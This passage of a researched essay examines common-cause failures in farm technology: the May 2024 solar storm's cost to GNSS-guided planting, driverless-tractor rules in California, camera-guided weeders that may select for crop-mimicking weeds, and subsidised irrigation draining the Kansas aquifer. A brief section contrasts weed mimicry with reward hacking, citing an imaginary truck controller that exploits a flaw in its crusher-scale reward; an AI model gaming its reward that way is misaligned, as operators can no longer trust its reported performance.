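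The $500 million in Castillo's headline came from Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, who also put the loss at about $1 an acre on affected farms. These figures are inconsistent. Farmers planted about 240 million acres of the main field crops in 2024, so a loss of $1 an acre would total only $240 million even if the storm had affected every acre.

Griffin and colleagues published a fuller estimate in March 2025, covering corn in 12 Midwestern states. They multiplied the yield lost per delayed acre by the acres a planter covers in an hour, the length of the outage and the number of farms affected. In Illinois, for example, a 16-row planter covers 21.2 acres an hour, so a four-hour outage delays 84.8 acres. If those acres are planted three weeks late, their expected yield falls from 98% of its potential to 74%, a loss of about 49 bushels an acre. The farm loses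 4,132 bushels in total, worth $16,526 at $4 a bushel.

Nobody knew how many farms had stopped, how large their planters were or how late they planted the missed acres, so the economists modeled a range of scenarios. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest delays.

| Share of guided farms affected | Planter | One-week delay | Three-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12-row | 17.4 million bushels ($70 million) | 105.9 million ($424 million) |
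| 25% | 16-row | 23.5 million ($94 million) | 141.2 million ($565 million) |
| 75% | 12-row | 52.9 million ($212 million) | 317.9 million ($1.27 billion) |
| 75% | 16-row | 70.6 million ($282 million) | 423.8 million ($1.70 billion) |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and three assumptions account for the whole difference. Raising the share of farms from 25% to 75% triples the loss, the larger planter adds a third, and the longer delay multiplies it by six (3 × 4/3 × 6 = 24).

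The measured inputs include average yields, planting progress and the number of farms with guidance. The outage's length, four hours, comes from farmers' reports. The 25% and 75% are low and high guesses, because no one knows how many farms use each kind of correction signal. The calculation also counts all farms with guidance, whether or not they grow corn, and assumes that each affected planter would otherwise have worked for the whole four hours. But Griffin and colleagues note that many farms kept planting.

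The 24% loss for a three-week delay is doubtful too. Griffin and colleagues took it from a farm planning model that includes the difficulty of harvesting late corn on time. Field research in Illinois, which they also cite, leaves out that difficulty and suggests a loss of about 10% for a similar delay. Using 10% would cut the top estimate to about 177 million bushels. On the other hand, the estimates leave out other crops and the value of lost planting data.

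The press coverage has mostly dropped these conditions. Klaudt (2025), in *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?*, gave an "assumed" loss of $565 million, which matches the scenario with a quarter of farms affected, 16-row planters and a three-week delay. Live Science attached a loss of more than $500 million to the research on position errors, which had not estimated losses. MPR News reported losses of more than $1 billion, with an average of $17,000 per affected farm. In the March 2025 report, losses exceed $1 billion only in scenarios with 75% of farms affected and a three-week delay, and the largest loss for a representative farm in any state is about $17,000.

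The storm stopped many planters at a bad time and probably cost between tens of millions and several hundred million dollars. Even a loss of 424 million bushels would be less than five bushels for each acre of corn in the country, small enough that ordinary variation in the weather could hide it.

### The beta-factor

Engineers who design protective systems often install two of a component in case one fails. In functional safety, they account for events that disable both with the *beta-factor* (β), the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other.

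Suppose a tractor has two receivers, each out of action on 1% of days. If they fail independently, both are out on one day in 10,000. If β, the share of failures that come from a shared cause, is 10%, a shared cause takes out both on 0.1% of days, and separate failures coincide on another 0.008% (0.9% × 0.9%). Both are then out about one day in 900, so even a fairly small β removes most of the benefit of the second receiver. The checklist for estimating β in IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, gives a lower value if the components are well separated and use different technology.

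The same arithmetic works for a fleet. Imagine 10,000 machines, each idle on 1% of days.

| β | An ordinary day | A bad day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 100 idle, give or take 10 | About 130 idle, roughly once a year |
| 10% | About 90 idle | All 10,000 idle, about once in three years |
| 100% | None idle | All 10,000 idle, three or four times a year |

Every row averages 100 idle machines a day, so a fleet owner who looked only at the average would see no difference. But a region can cope with 100 idle machines by keeping spares or borrowing from a neighbour. When every machine stops, the neighbour has no working machine to lend. Griffin and colleagues similarly point out that hiring extra planters before a storm would be hard when everyone wanted them at once.

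The table simplifies real storms. The simple beta-factor model assumes that a shared event stops everything, but the May 2024 storm affected some receivers much more than others. The model also ignores timing, even though the same storm in January would have cost corn growers almost nothing. In November 2025, another storm caused errors of more than 10 metres in parts of the United States, according to Space Daily's *The November 2025 geomagnetic superstorm pushed satellite-positioning errors beyond 10 metres* (2026). Researchers think it could have cost farmers hundreds of millions of dollars if it had struck during planting season.

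Estimating β from experience would also have been misleading, because farmers adopted guidance mostly during the unusually quiet solar cycle of about 2009 to 2019. Griffin and colleagues count 14 days since 2000 with disturbances close to the top of the standard scale, and none fell in that cycle. Even ten years of excellent field records would have given a manufacturer almost no evidence about severe storms.

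### Backups and who would pay for them

Buying from several manufacturers would have done little to protect a fleet in May 2024, because the storm affected all brands. Protecting a fleet against a storm requires machines that navigate in different ways. Using several suppliers is a better defence against a faulty software update.

Mechanical row markers are, in principle, the cheapest alternative to satellite guidance. Farmers who had them "weren't affected at all", Castillo reported, and a reader quoted in Strip-Till Farmer's *How May's Geomagnetic Storms Impacted 2024 Planting Season* (2024) argued for keeping them on planters. Markers are harder to use on the widest machines, and some new machines may not allow them. A Minnesota corn grower told MPR News that the farm's John Deere had no switch for planting manually. Cameras could also guide planters. Camera-guided weeders already follow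 rows of crops, but a planter works on bare soil and would have to follow some other mark, such as its own previous pass.

Newer receivers also helped, as those that could use four satellite systems coped better than those limited to two. A John Deere dealer told customers during the storm that the newer receivers had still lost accuracy and were "not a cure-all", though a product manager in the company's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm* promises accuracy to within an inch "no matter what's going on in outer space".

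It is less clear which correction signal a farmer should buy. Griffin and colleagues relay anecdotal reports that RTK using a network of base stations worked better than RTK using a single station, but GPS World's *Analysis of geomagnetic storm shows need for mitigation during ionospheric disruptions* describes network-based systems as likely to have had errors for longer.

Warnings are useful mainly because they save farmers from hunting for a fault that isn't there. Griffin and colleagues doubt that warnings would save much corn, since most farms already plant as fast as they can in May. LandMark Implement, a dealer, now texts customers when a storm is coming. Its *Geomagnetic Storm Message*, sent before a moderate storm one June, mainly advised customers to stop and wait. It also described a setting that lets a receiver run longer without corrections from the base station, which is best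 switched on before a bad storm arrives.

The farmer has the most direct reason to pay for a backup, but perhaps not a strong one. Griffin and colleagues count only two years since 2000 (2005 and 2024) in which severe storms hit the main planting period. At that rate, a loss of $2,000 to $17,000 on an Illinois farm averages roughly $170 to $1,300 a year. The lower figure would not justify much new equipment. Manufacturers lose little when planting stops and can sell upgrades afterwards, though a reputation for failing in May would hurt them. Government is well placed to provide forecasts, because one forecast serves every farm and no single farmer would pay for it.

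Nobody in this list has much reason to pay to keep the region's whole harvest stable. If the storm had cut the corn crop noticeably, buyers would have paid higher prices and farms that kept planting would have gained. Experts told MPR News there had been no widespread upgrades since 2024.

### Without a driver

Most of the tractors in the storm had someone in the cab, so the case is only indirect evidence about driverless fleets. The drivers saw their tractors wander, stopped them and sometimes carried on, steering by hand. A driverless tractor with the same receiver might have kept going, since its accuracy reading could have looked normal. A virtual fence would not reliably have stopped it at the edge of the field, because the tractor would have used the same wrong position to check whether it had reached the fence. Radar or cameras could still have detected a person in the way, but they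 could not have detected that the rows were 10 feet out of place.

The drivers were only a limited safeguard, however. Many could do no more than park, because their planters had come to depend too heavily on guidance to work without it. LandMark also warned in a later message that everything may look fine from the cab until someone gets out and measures the rows. A driverless tractor that compared its satellite position with its wheel movements and a camera might detect a drift sooner than a tired driver would. Whether manufacturers would include such a check is an engineering question, and no machine in the storm pursued a goal of its own.

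California requires an operator at the controls of any self-propelled farm machine whenever it is moving, for different reasons. The rule dates from the 1970s, when the state wanted to prevent rollovers and stop workers from jumping off moving machines. The operator may stand elsewhere on the machine only if it goes no faster than 2 mph and the controls are within 10 feet, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

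The Cal/OSHA Standards Board has twice refused to change this, after petitions in 2019 and 2021. Its 2022 decision cites a staff finding that federal rules do not specifically address driverless farm machines. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, has since clarified that these machines may work where no employees are in the danger zone, which in practice means empty fields.

An advisory committee met three times, most recently in August 2025, and found almost no injury data, largely because accident records don't separate driverless tractors from ordinary ones. Board staff then set out four options, which Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* describes:

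- Allow only light, slow, low-powered machines near workers.
- Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing.
- Approve each machine before sale and require reports of accidents and near misses.
- Make no new rule for now.

Growers want driverless machines allowed while the state collects data, and unions want the data first. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, told The Mendocino Voice that the existing law prevents anyone from collecting that data in California. He slightly overstated the problem, since the state can grant experimental exemptions and gave one to the tractor maker Monarch. But Monarch laid off 97 workers in November 2025, and one company's trial would not have settled the dispute anyway. At the end of August 2026, the operator rule was still in force and the board had given no formal notice of a new one.

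Outside California, the main reference is an international standard, ISO 18497. A 2024 edition in several parts replaces the 2018 version. The first part, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), gives design principles for partly and fully autonomous farm machines and covers what manufacturers should tell buyers about the remaining risks. ISO says that another part covers systems that protect people and objects in a machine's path, and that a part on testing does not apply to machines made before its publication. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and California's staff found no binding safety rules anywhere specific to self-propelled autonomous farm equipment.

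California's options, as Agri-Pulse describes them, concern individual machines and the people near them. None limits how many tractors may depend on one signal. Reports of near misses would at least record how far driverless tractors strayed in the next storm. Nobody seems to have collected such a record for crewed tractors in 2024.

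## Weeding machines and weeds that resemble crops

Weeding machines may change the weeds they are built to kill, whereas planting corn had no effect on the solar storm of May 2024. If a machine regularly misses one kind of weed, that kind produces more of the next generation's seed.

### How a machine picks its targets

Some weeding machines don't need to tell plants apart. In a fallow field, where no crop is growing, any living plant is a weed, so a sprayer's sensor only has to detect green against brown soil. Farmers have used these sprayers on large fallow fields since the 1990s, according to *Weed detection to weed recognition* (Coleman, Bender and colleagues, 2022).

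Inside a crop, the machine has to distinguish one green plant from another. It uses a *classifier*, a program that assigns plants in an image to categories such as wheat or ryegrass. In early classifiers, programmers chose the cues, drawing on colour, shape, texture and the layout of the planting. Modern classifiers learn their cues from photographs that people have labelled. During training, the program repeatedly predicts a label, compares it with the right one and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error.

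John Deere's See & Spray has cameras along its boom that scan more than 2,500 square feet a second, and its software triggers individual nozzles to spray the weeds it identifies (John Deere, 2025). Hoes need finer control. *A Review of Robotic Weeding Modalities for Site-Specific Weed Management* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes hoeing robots that plan each movement from the weed's position, a safety zone around the crop plants and the reach of the tool. Growing Produce's *Laser Weed Control in the Farm Field* reports that Carbon Robotics' LaserWeeder also uses cameras to distinguish weeds from crops in real time.

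All these machines are designed, in effect, to kill whatever the classifier labels a weed. The farmer wants to get rid of plants that harm the crop, which is slightly different. If the classifier labels a harmful weed as wheat, the machine leaves it alone.

Somebody also has to decide what the machine does when it can't clearly tell a weed from the crop. If it sprays on weak evidence, it kills some of the crop, and if it waits for strong evidence, it spares some weeds. Eugene Law, a weed ecologist at Ohio State University, says in GROW's *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection* that programmers and users will have to choose which kind of error to accept.

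### Acres and accuracy

John Deere's *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024) reports that See & Spray treated more than 1 million acres that year. In 2025 it treated more than 5 million acres (about 2 million hectares), with a fleet that PNW Ag Network's *John Deere milestone* puts at over 1,000 machines. Farm Equipment's *Deere reports growth in See and Spray and planter technology adoption* reports that in August 2026 a John Deere executive said the acreage had grown significantly again and about a third of the North American sprayers on order included the system. The model year 2027 version can also work in wheat, barley, canola, sugar beets and edible beans, according to AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026).

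John Deere reports average herbicide savings of 59% in 2024, nearly 50% in 2025 and more than 50% in 2026. These figures count everything the nozzles left unsprayed, including any weeds the cameras missed. In 2025 the company introduced a pricing plan that ties its fee to unsprayed acres, so a missed weed can count as a small saving. Farmers with weedy fields would presumably complain or stop paying, but they can't tell from the savings figure alone how many weeds survived.

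Most accuracy figures come from researchers' photographs. The first attempt to identify plant species by computer, in 1986, got 69% right across eight crops and weeds. *Deep learning-based object detection model for location and recognition of weeds* (Akhtari, Navid and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a model found 508 of 535 weeds, about 95%, in 36 images of cereal fields. *Technology-driven approaches to intelligent mechanical weed control* (Das, Upadhyay and Sun, 2025) repeats the maker's figure of 99% for a commercial hoeing machine that works in vegetables. The crops and tests differ too much to rank these systems.

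A machine can also find a weed and fail to kill it. Gao and colleagues describe hoes that miss because the ground is wet or stony, the tool responds late, or leaves are in the way. These misses depend little on what the weed looks like, so they don't favour weeds that resemble the crop.

### The mimicry hypothesis

Guy Coleman, who led the 2022 review, thinks image-based weeding could select for weeds that resemble the crop, a resemblance biologists call *crop mimicry*. It involves a crop, a weed that looks like it, and a "dupe", Coleman's term for the person or machine that can't tell them apart.

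Hand weeding has already produced weeds that mimic crops. Some barnyardgrass, a common weed of rice, looks so much like young rice that people weeding by hand leave it alone. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* describes genetic evidence that hand weeding helped this form spread from the Yangtze region about 1,000 years ago. Farmers pulled out the weeds they noticed, and the ones they overlooked set seed. In *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, Fan recalls a growing trial that supplied part of the evidence, with more than 800 samples planted three times each in a paddy in 2017 and about 250 of them tested again the next year. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* notes that false flax, another classic mimic, looks like flax, matures at a similar time and has seeds of a similar size.

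Hand weeding probably changed barnyardgrass, and Coleman asks in the GROW article, "If that selection led to mimicry, why shouldn't algorithms?" Coleman adds that the machines will cover much larger areas, more often, than that hand weeding did.

In the doctoral thesis *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems* (2024), Coleman tested the idea on annual ryegrass, a weed of wheat. After two generations of selection for resemblance to wheat, the ryegrass had become more wheat-like in shape. The heritability of the change was 0.43, meaning that offspring kept about 43% of the chosen parents' difference from the average. Ryegrass therefore has the inherited variation that mimicry needs, but a field sprayer may select much less strictly than the researchers did when they chose the parents.

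As of December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a weed population in the field that came to resemble a crop because of a weeding machine. This is weak evidence that it won't happen, because the machines are new. John Deere released See & Spray in 2021, at first only for fallow fields, and has only now extended it to wheat.

The closest parallel with a machine is *harvest weed seed control*, in which farmers destroy the weed seeds that enter the combine harvester. Plants that flower early can drop their seeds before the combine arrives. In GROW's *Can Weeds Adapt to Beat Harvest Weed Seed Control?*, the Australian researcher Michael Ashworth describes selecting wild radish for early flowering. Five generations of selection cut the time from emergence to flowering from 52 days to 23, but the shift was smaller than expected when Ashworth modelled it under field conditions. The effect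 Coleman hypothesizes could easily be clear in the greenhouse and modest on farms too.

### Four generations to half the field

Some simple arithmetic shows how fast mimicry could spread if conditions favoured it. Suppose 1% of ordinary weeds survive a machine, compared with 10% of a rare look-alike that starts as one weed in 10,000. The look-alikes survive ten times as often, so their odds rise tenfold each generation:

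odds after *n* generations = (1/9,999) × (0.10/0.01)ⁿ

After four generations, the odds are about even.

| Generation | Look-alikes as a share of all weeds | Share of all weeds that survive the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 9% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 91% | 9.2% |

A farmer would have little warning, because the machine works almost as well through the second generation as it did when new, and two generations later five times as many weeds get through.

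The model assumes that look-alikes pass their appearance on in full, that they produce as many seeds as other weeds, and that every seed either sprouts the next year or dies. None of these is true of real weeds, and each difference usually slows the change.

A weed that looks like the crop seldom passes on the full resemblance. If it cross-pollinates and look-alikes are rare, it will mostly mate with ordinary weeds, which dilutes the resemblance in its offspring. If many genes affect appearance, the whole population is likely to look gradually more like the crop.

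Weeds that look like crops may also produce fewer seeds, which Fan lists as an open question. If look-alikes produced half as many seeds as other weeds, the ratio of look-alikes to other weeds would rise fivefold each generation, and look-alikes would make up half the population in about six generations. If they produced a tenth as many, their share would not grow.

Old seed in the soil, which weed scientists call the *seed bank*, also slows the change. If half of each year's weeds sprouted from old seed with the original mix of types, look-alikes would make up only 6% of the weeds after four generations. A real seed bank would gradually fill with look-alike seed, so it would mostly delay their spread rather than prevent it.

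The survival rates matter just as much. Akhtari and colleagues' model missed about 5% of weeds. If 5% of ordinary weeds survived and the look-alikes still survived 10% of the time, the ratio of look-alikes to ordinary weeds would only double each generation, and the look-alikes would take about 13 generations to reach half the population. If they also produced half as many seeds as ordinary weeds, they would have no advantage. But look-alikes that the machine never killed could reach half the population in two generations if only 1% of ordinary weeds survived. The hypothesis therefore depends on numbers that researchers would have to measure in real fields.

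### One classifier over two million hectares

A thousand sprayers follow the same arithmetic as one but encounter far more weeds. Suppose a convincing look-alike appears once in 10 billion seedlings, and each hectare has 100,000 seedlings. A 100-hectare farm would have one every 1,000 years on average. Two million hectares, about the area See & Spray treated in 2025, would have 20 every year. If one in ten survived to set seed, that would be two a year.

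Shared software then helps the look-alikes spread. If a weed survives one sprayer, its offspring have the same advantage on any neighbouring farm that runs the same classifier. If the farms ran classifiers trained on different images, one machine might kill weeds that another had missed.

Mimicry doesn't require shared software, though. People who weeded rice by hand had similar enough eyesight that a weed evolved that fooled most of them. A fleet mainly adds area and repetition. Mimicry also develops more slowly than the common-cause failure of May 2024. It spreads over several growing seasons, which leaves time to respond if somebody notices it.

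### Retraining and other defences

The obvious defence is to retrain the classifier. Developers could add pictures of look-alikes to the training set and send out the new version before the next crop. Software can change much faster than weeds. An annual weed usually has one generation a year, while John Deere gave See & Spray users several new features in a free update for the 2025 season. Developers could also add infrared or other sensors, which Law thinks could separate plants that look alike to a person.

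But somebody has to find the look-alikes first. The newest See & Spray also uses its cameras to map weeds across the field. If the map depends on the same classifier, it will leave out the weeds the sprayer missed, and the farmer will see a clean field on the screen. Walking through the crop before harvest would be a better check.

Another defence is to recognise the crop by its position. Seed drills sow at regular spacings, so it is easier to find the crop plants and hoe everything else than to find each weed, according to *Crop detection technologies, mechanical weeding executive parts and working performance*. This would kill even a look-alike if it grew between the rows. Offspring mostly don't inherit the exact spot where a seed falls, so selection has much less inherited variation to act on. The method is less effective against weeds right beside a crop plant, and a stored map of seed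 positions can't show that a seedling has died or moved.

Spraying a wider patch would also help, though it would save less herbicide. Food Online (2025) reports that Rothamsted Research, an English agricultural institute, helped train a Bosch camera system to recognise black-grass, and that the system sprays the area where the weed is growing. The spray therefore also hits any look-alike surrounded by ordinary black-grass.

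Coleman advises combining several methods of weed control, but they need to detect weeds in different ways. If the same algorithm guides both a hoe and a sprayer, Coleman points out, that algorithm still determines which weeds survive. Gao and colleagues describe a trend towards robots that combine several tools. Adding a laser to a camera-guided hoe may kill more of the weeds the camera finds, but it won't affect those the camera misses.

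Even an independent weeding method may not slow the rise in look-alikes' share of the weeds. If a second treatment kills 90% of both kinds, look-alikes still survive ten times as often as ordinary weeds. But far fewer weeds survive in total, so a rare type may die out by chance before it spreads. Using the camera-guided machine only every other year would make the look-alikes' share rise about half as fast.

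Farmers may start mixing weeding methods too late. *New Illinois study explores adoption of robotic weeding to fight superweeds*, from the University of Illinois, describes a model of small robots that hoe corn fields to control waterhemp, a weed resistant to several herbicides. In the model, farmers who plan one year at a time keep spraying until the herbicides stop working, then switch entirely to robots in the seventh year. Those who plan ahead start using robots when as few as one seed in a million is resistant. They earn less at first but more after the sixth year. A farmer on a one-year lease has little reason to wait for the later gains, and might not pay to prevent weeds that resemble crops either.

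Law argues more generally that computers make fewer errors than people because they don't get tired, bored or hot. That is a good reason to expect cleaner fields, but a machine that removes random errors and keeps systematic ones can also select more strongly for weeds that look like crops. Suppose a tired crew overlooks 10% of all weeds at random and otherwise judges plants exactly as the machine does. Then 10.9% of ordinary weeds survive, compared with 19% of look-alikes. The crew leaves about ten times as many weeds as the machine at first, but look-alikes take about 17 generations to reach half the population, compared with four under the machine.

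### How this differs from reward hacking

In reward hacking, the controller learns to exploit a flaw in its reward, as the imaginary truck's controller did at the crusher scale. With the sprayer, the weeds can change while the classifier stays the same, because the sprayer kills the weeds it recognises and leaves the others to reproduce. The ryegrass population adapts to the machine's specification without any planning by the plants or the machine.

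A developer could keep a well-behaved truck controller from learning new behavior by stopping its training, but a weed classifier left unchanged would keep sparing the same look-alikes, which could then spread. Testing before sale wouldn't solve this either, because a look-alike that makes up one weed in 10,000 would probably not be in the test photographs. Amodei and colleagues illustrate distributional shift with a cleaning robot that moves to a new workplace, but a sprayer could encounter it by working in the same field long enough for the weeds there to change.

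A wheat field full of missed ryegrass is a failure by the test of what the operator would say, since the farmer would say that the machine couldn't cope. Dealing with it takes weed science and regular testing on the weeds that survived last season, but no theory of machine goals. Manufacturers do need to plan for the fact that a classifier can become less accurate without any part breaking, possibly sooner the more farmers use it.

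## Efficient irrigation and the falling aquifer in Kansas

A centre-pivot irrigator can help to drain an aquifer while working correctly for decades, whereas a weeding machine that spares look-alike weeds is in error. The irrigator is a long pipe on wheeled towers that circles a fixed point and sprinkles the crop beneath it. Its task is to put a chosen depth of water on one circle of land, typically 126 acres of a 160-acre square.

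The center pivot was developed in Nebraska in the early 1950s, according to *Irrigation technology development and adoption challenges* (2025). It spread quickly after its patent expired in 1969 and manufacturers began to compete. In the sandhills of western Kansas, the number of pivots rose from 1,084 in 1972 to 2,826 in 1975, according to Cameron-Harp's *Water Resource Management and Irrigation in Kansas* (2025).

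These pivots drew on the same water, but they were not a fleet in the strict sense because nothing connected their controls. Agriculture uses 99% of the groundwater pumped from the High Plains aquifer, which lies under parts of eight states. In parts of southwestern Kansas and the Texas panhandle, the water table has fallen by more than 150 feet. Older irrigation methods also contributed, but a fall of that size in a regional stock meets the definition of planetary scale, which no fleet of driverless haul trucks has yet reached.

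### The subsidy for dropped nozzles

Before pivots, most farmers in western Kansas used flood irrigation, in which water runs down furrows between the rows and soaks in. Flood irrigation needs flat land and good soil. Pivots work on rolling ground, but standard ones lose some water to evaporation and wind. *Dropped nozzles*, which hang just above the crop, reduce this loss.

Engineers define *irrigation efficiency* as the share of applied water that the crop uses. It is typically about 70% for flood irrigation, 85% for a standard pivot and 90% for one with dropped nozzles. State and federal programmes paid up to 75% of the cost of new equipment, and Kansas farmers received more than $5.5 million between 1998 and 2005. Officials expected farmers who wasted less water to pump less.

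In *Does Efficient Irrigation Technology Lead to Reduced Groundwater Extraction?*, Pfeiffer and Lin (2010) tested that expectation with unusually good records. For about 20,000 wells in each year from 1996 to 2005, they knew how much water the farmer pumped, which irrigation system was used and which crops were watered. The average well supplied 129 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is enough water to cover one acre one foot deep).

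The economists treated pumping as the result of three decisions: which crops to plant, how many acres to give each, and how much water to apply. With crops and acreage held fixed, a standard pivot used 15.4 acre-feet less per well than flood irrigation, and a pivot with dropped nozzles used 11 acre-feet less, so the dropped nozzles saved no water over a standard pivot. Farmers with either kind of pivot also planted about 26 more acres of corn, which needs a lot of water, than those who flooded their fields. Once the economists included changes in crops and acreage, both kinds of pivot were associated with more pumping than flood irrigation.

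This comparison can't show causation, since a farmer who already plans to grow more corn may buy better nozzles for it. Pfeiffer and Lin therefore used differences in the subsidy between counties. Some counties received more money than others, which made farmers there more likely to install the nozzles. If the money affected pumping only through the nozzles, comparing counties would reveal the nozzles' effect. By this method, dropped nozzles caused farmers to plant more corn and soybeans, and a 1% increase in the share of land under them raised the water pumped per farmed acre by 1.7%, compared with standard pivots.

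The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The economists' draft gives the 1.7% as an extra 8,800 acre-feet a year for an average county, but 1.7% of the average county's pumping is only about 1,170 acre-feet. The larger figure would mean 2.7 extra acre-feet for each acre converted, when irrigated land in the average county received about 0.9 acre-feet per acre in total. The economists also controlled for the amount of farmland and the change in the water table, but they could not test their assumption that the subsidy affected pumping only through the nozzles.

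The published version, Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell (2014), keeps the main conclusion that the change increased extraction on average, partly because farmers changed crops. In a plain-language account, Lin adds that many farmers extended irrigation to poorer soils or grew more corn, alfalfa and soybeans. The draft only partly supports this, because total irrigated area stayed roughly constant and the comparison based on the subsidy showed less alfalfa.

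Kansas water rights did little to prevent such changes. Each right allows a fixed amount of pumping a year, so a farmer who saves water on one crop can legally use it on another. Most farmers also pump less than their rights allow. According to Cameron-Harp's 2026 presentation to farmers, *Does Flexibility Save Water?*, the average irrigation operation had permission to pump 376 acre-feet a year between 2001 and 2021 and used 167. Together, the individual limits allowed more than twice as much water as farmers pumped.

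### The water balance

More efficient irrigation can also drain an aquifer faster when farms pump the same amount of water. Suppose a farm pumps 100 units. The crop uses 70 and the other 30 seep back into the aquifer, so the aquifer loses 70. With a more efficient system, the crop uses 90 and only 10 seep back. The farm's meter still reads 100, but the aquifer now loses 90.

| | Pumped | Used by the crop | Seeps back | Net loss |
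|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| New system, same pumping | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| New system, same crop use | 77.8 | 70 | 7.8 | 70 |

The extra 20 units go into higher yields, a crop that needs more water, or more land. In the last row, the farmer grows the same crop as before and pumps 22% less, but the aquifer drains just as fast because the water no longer pumped is water that used to return to it.

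The result depends on where the wasted water goes. If *e* is the irrigation efficiency and *r* is the share of the waste that seeps back, then

net loss = crop use × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*e*]

When all the wasted water returns (*r* = 1), the net loss equals the crop's use, so efficiency makes no difference. When none returns (*r* = 0), every gain in efficiency saves water, provided the crop uses no more than before.

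Dropped nozzles are closer to the second case, since they mainly reduce evaporation and drift. Raising efficiency from 85% to 90% would let a farmer grow the same crop with about 5.6% less pumping, and nearly all of that would be a real saving. If the nozzles increased depletion in Kansas, it was mostly because farmers changed what they grew. The loss of seepage matters more when farmers abandon flood irrigation.

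The same thing has happened elsewhere. According to Policy Forum, subsidised drip irrigation in Morocco reduced the water returning to aquifers that farmers were already overusing. *The irrigation efficiency trap* (Morrisett, Van Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes how sensible decisions on individual farms can produce poor results for a whole river basin in Idaho, where irrigation water had long helped to refill the aquifer.

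*The paradox of irrigation efficiency* (Grafton, Williams and colleagues, 2018) argues that the problem is general. Irrigation accounts for about 70% of the water people extract worldwide, and governments often subsidise efficiency in the belief that it frees water for cities or rivers. The paper concludes that it rarely does, and recommends that governments also measure where the water goes and cap extraction.

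### Studies that found no rebound

The claim that better nozzles made Kansas farmers pump more is now in dispute. In *Efficiency and Water Use*, Cameron-Harp and Hendricks (2025) found no significant evidence that two changes in irrigation technology increased water use through greater efficiency. They also showed that two-way fixed effects, a standard statistical method, can get the direction of the effect wrong when farms switch at different times.

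Suppose one farm switches in 2001, cutting its pumping from 100 to 90 that year and to 80 the next. A second farm switches in 2002 and cuts its pumping from 100 to 95. Part of the method's estimate comes from comparing the second farm with the first. In 2002, the second farm cut its pumping by 5 and the first by 10, so this comparison treats the second farm's switch as a 5-unit increase in pumping, even though both farms pumped less.

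In *A Clean SWEEP?*, Picciotto (2025) treats this as a reason to doubt the 2014 Kansas result. The criticism may not apply to the earlier draft's 1.7% estimate, which came from comparing subsidies across counties, but that estimate has other problems.

According to Cameron-Harp's 2025 presentation, farmers who moved from flood irrigation to pivots cut their withdrawals immediately, while the effects of low-pressure nozzles were small and statistically insignificant at first. The depth of water applied to irrigated land in Kansas fell by 24% between 1998 and 2018, mostly because farmers switched from furrows to sprinklers. This is evidence against the idea that efficiency always backfires, but weaker evidence that the aquifer benefited, because a farm in the example above could cut its pumping by 22% without saving the aquifer any water. How much water Kansas saved depends on how much of the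 furrow water ever reached the water table, which is 125 feet down on average.

The two sides disagree more about statistics than about policy. Neither found that dropped nozzles substantially reduced pumping in the short run, and Cameron-Harp told farmers in 2026 that a technology subsidy "is not a conservation policy unless something also constrains the total".

Water rights may explain some of the mixed results. Picciotto compared farms that received a California irrigation subsidy with farms that applied but did not get one. On average, the subsidy had no significant effect on water use or choice of crop. But farms with access to river or canal water switched to crops that need more water, while those relying only on groundwater did not. Picciotto attributes this difference to California's requirement that rights holders put surface water to "beneficial use", which gives farmers a reason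 to use their whole entitlement.

### How many farms share the water

A study from India suggests that efficient irrigation does the most harm where many farms draw on the same water. *Climate Maladaptation and the Commons* (Basavappa and Pommer Muñoz, 2025) starts with a simple model in which a farmer's pumping lowers the water table and makes later pumping more expensive for everyone nearby. The farmer considers only a share of that future cost, 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is close to zero for a farm with an aquifer to itself and close to one for a farm that shares it with thousands of others.

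Better irrigation makes each unit of water more valuable, both now and in the future. A farmer with a private aquifer has reason to save some water for later, but one who shares an aquifer has more reason to use it now, because the neighbours may pump whatever is left.

The economists tested this on a $1.35 billion Indian programme that mainly subsidised drip irrigation and similar systems. They scored how much farms in each district share groundwater, based on how easily water moves sideways underground and how many farming households live there. The programme raised extraction by 11.0% where farms shared a great deal of water and cut it by 9.2% where they shared little, though the evidence for the cut is fairly weak. The two effects cancelled out, so anyone looking only at the average would have concluded that the programme had no effect.

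Where many users shared the aquifer, farmers grew more than one crop a year on more of their land. They pumped more in normal years and less in droughts, apparently because they had already drawn the water down. The machines and the subsidy were much the same in areas with less sharing, and the difference in pumping and cropping came from the number of other users.

### The pumping limit in Sheridan 6

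In northwestern Kansas, farmers in an area called Sheridan 6 asked the state to limit their pumping. In late 2012, officials approved the first *Local Enhanced Management Area*, in which local irrigators propose a limit and the state makes it binding. Each eligible acre could receive 55 inches of water over five years, which farmers could divide among the years as they liked. The state requires meters and can fine farmers up to $1,000 a day for exceeding the limit.

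*The Impacts of a Local Enhanced Management Area on Groundwater Use* (Lambert, Golden and colleagues, 2025) compared these wells with others within three miles of the boundary.

| Period | Sheridan 6, average acre-feet a year | Neighbours, average acre-feet a year | Sheridan 6, inches per eligible acre over five years | Neighbours, inches per eligible acre over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the limit | 25,200 | 24,000 | 64 | 58 |
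| 2013–2017 | 17,100 | 22,800 | 43 | 55 |
| 2018–2022 | 17,700 | 22,100 | 45 | 53 |

Lambert and colleagues estimate that, relative to the neighbours, the limit cut pumping by 24% in the first five years and by 12% in the next five, after allowing for rain, crops and differences between wells. Irrigated area did not change significantly. Farmers briefly replaced some corn with sorghum and wheat, but mostly they put less water on the same land.

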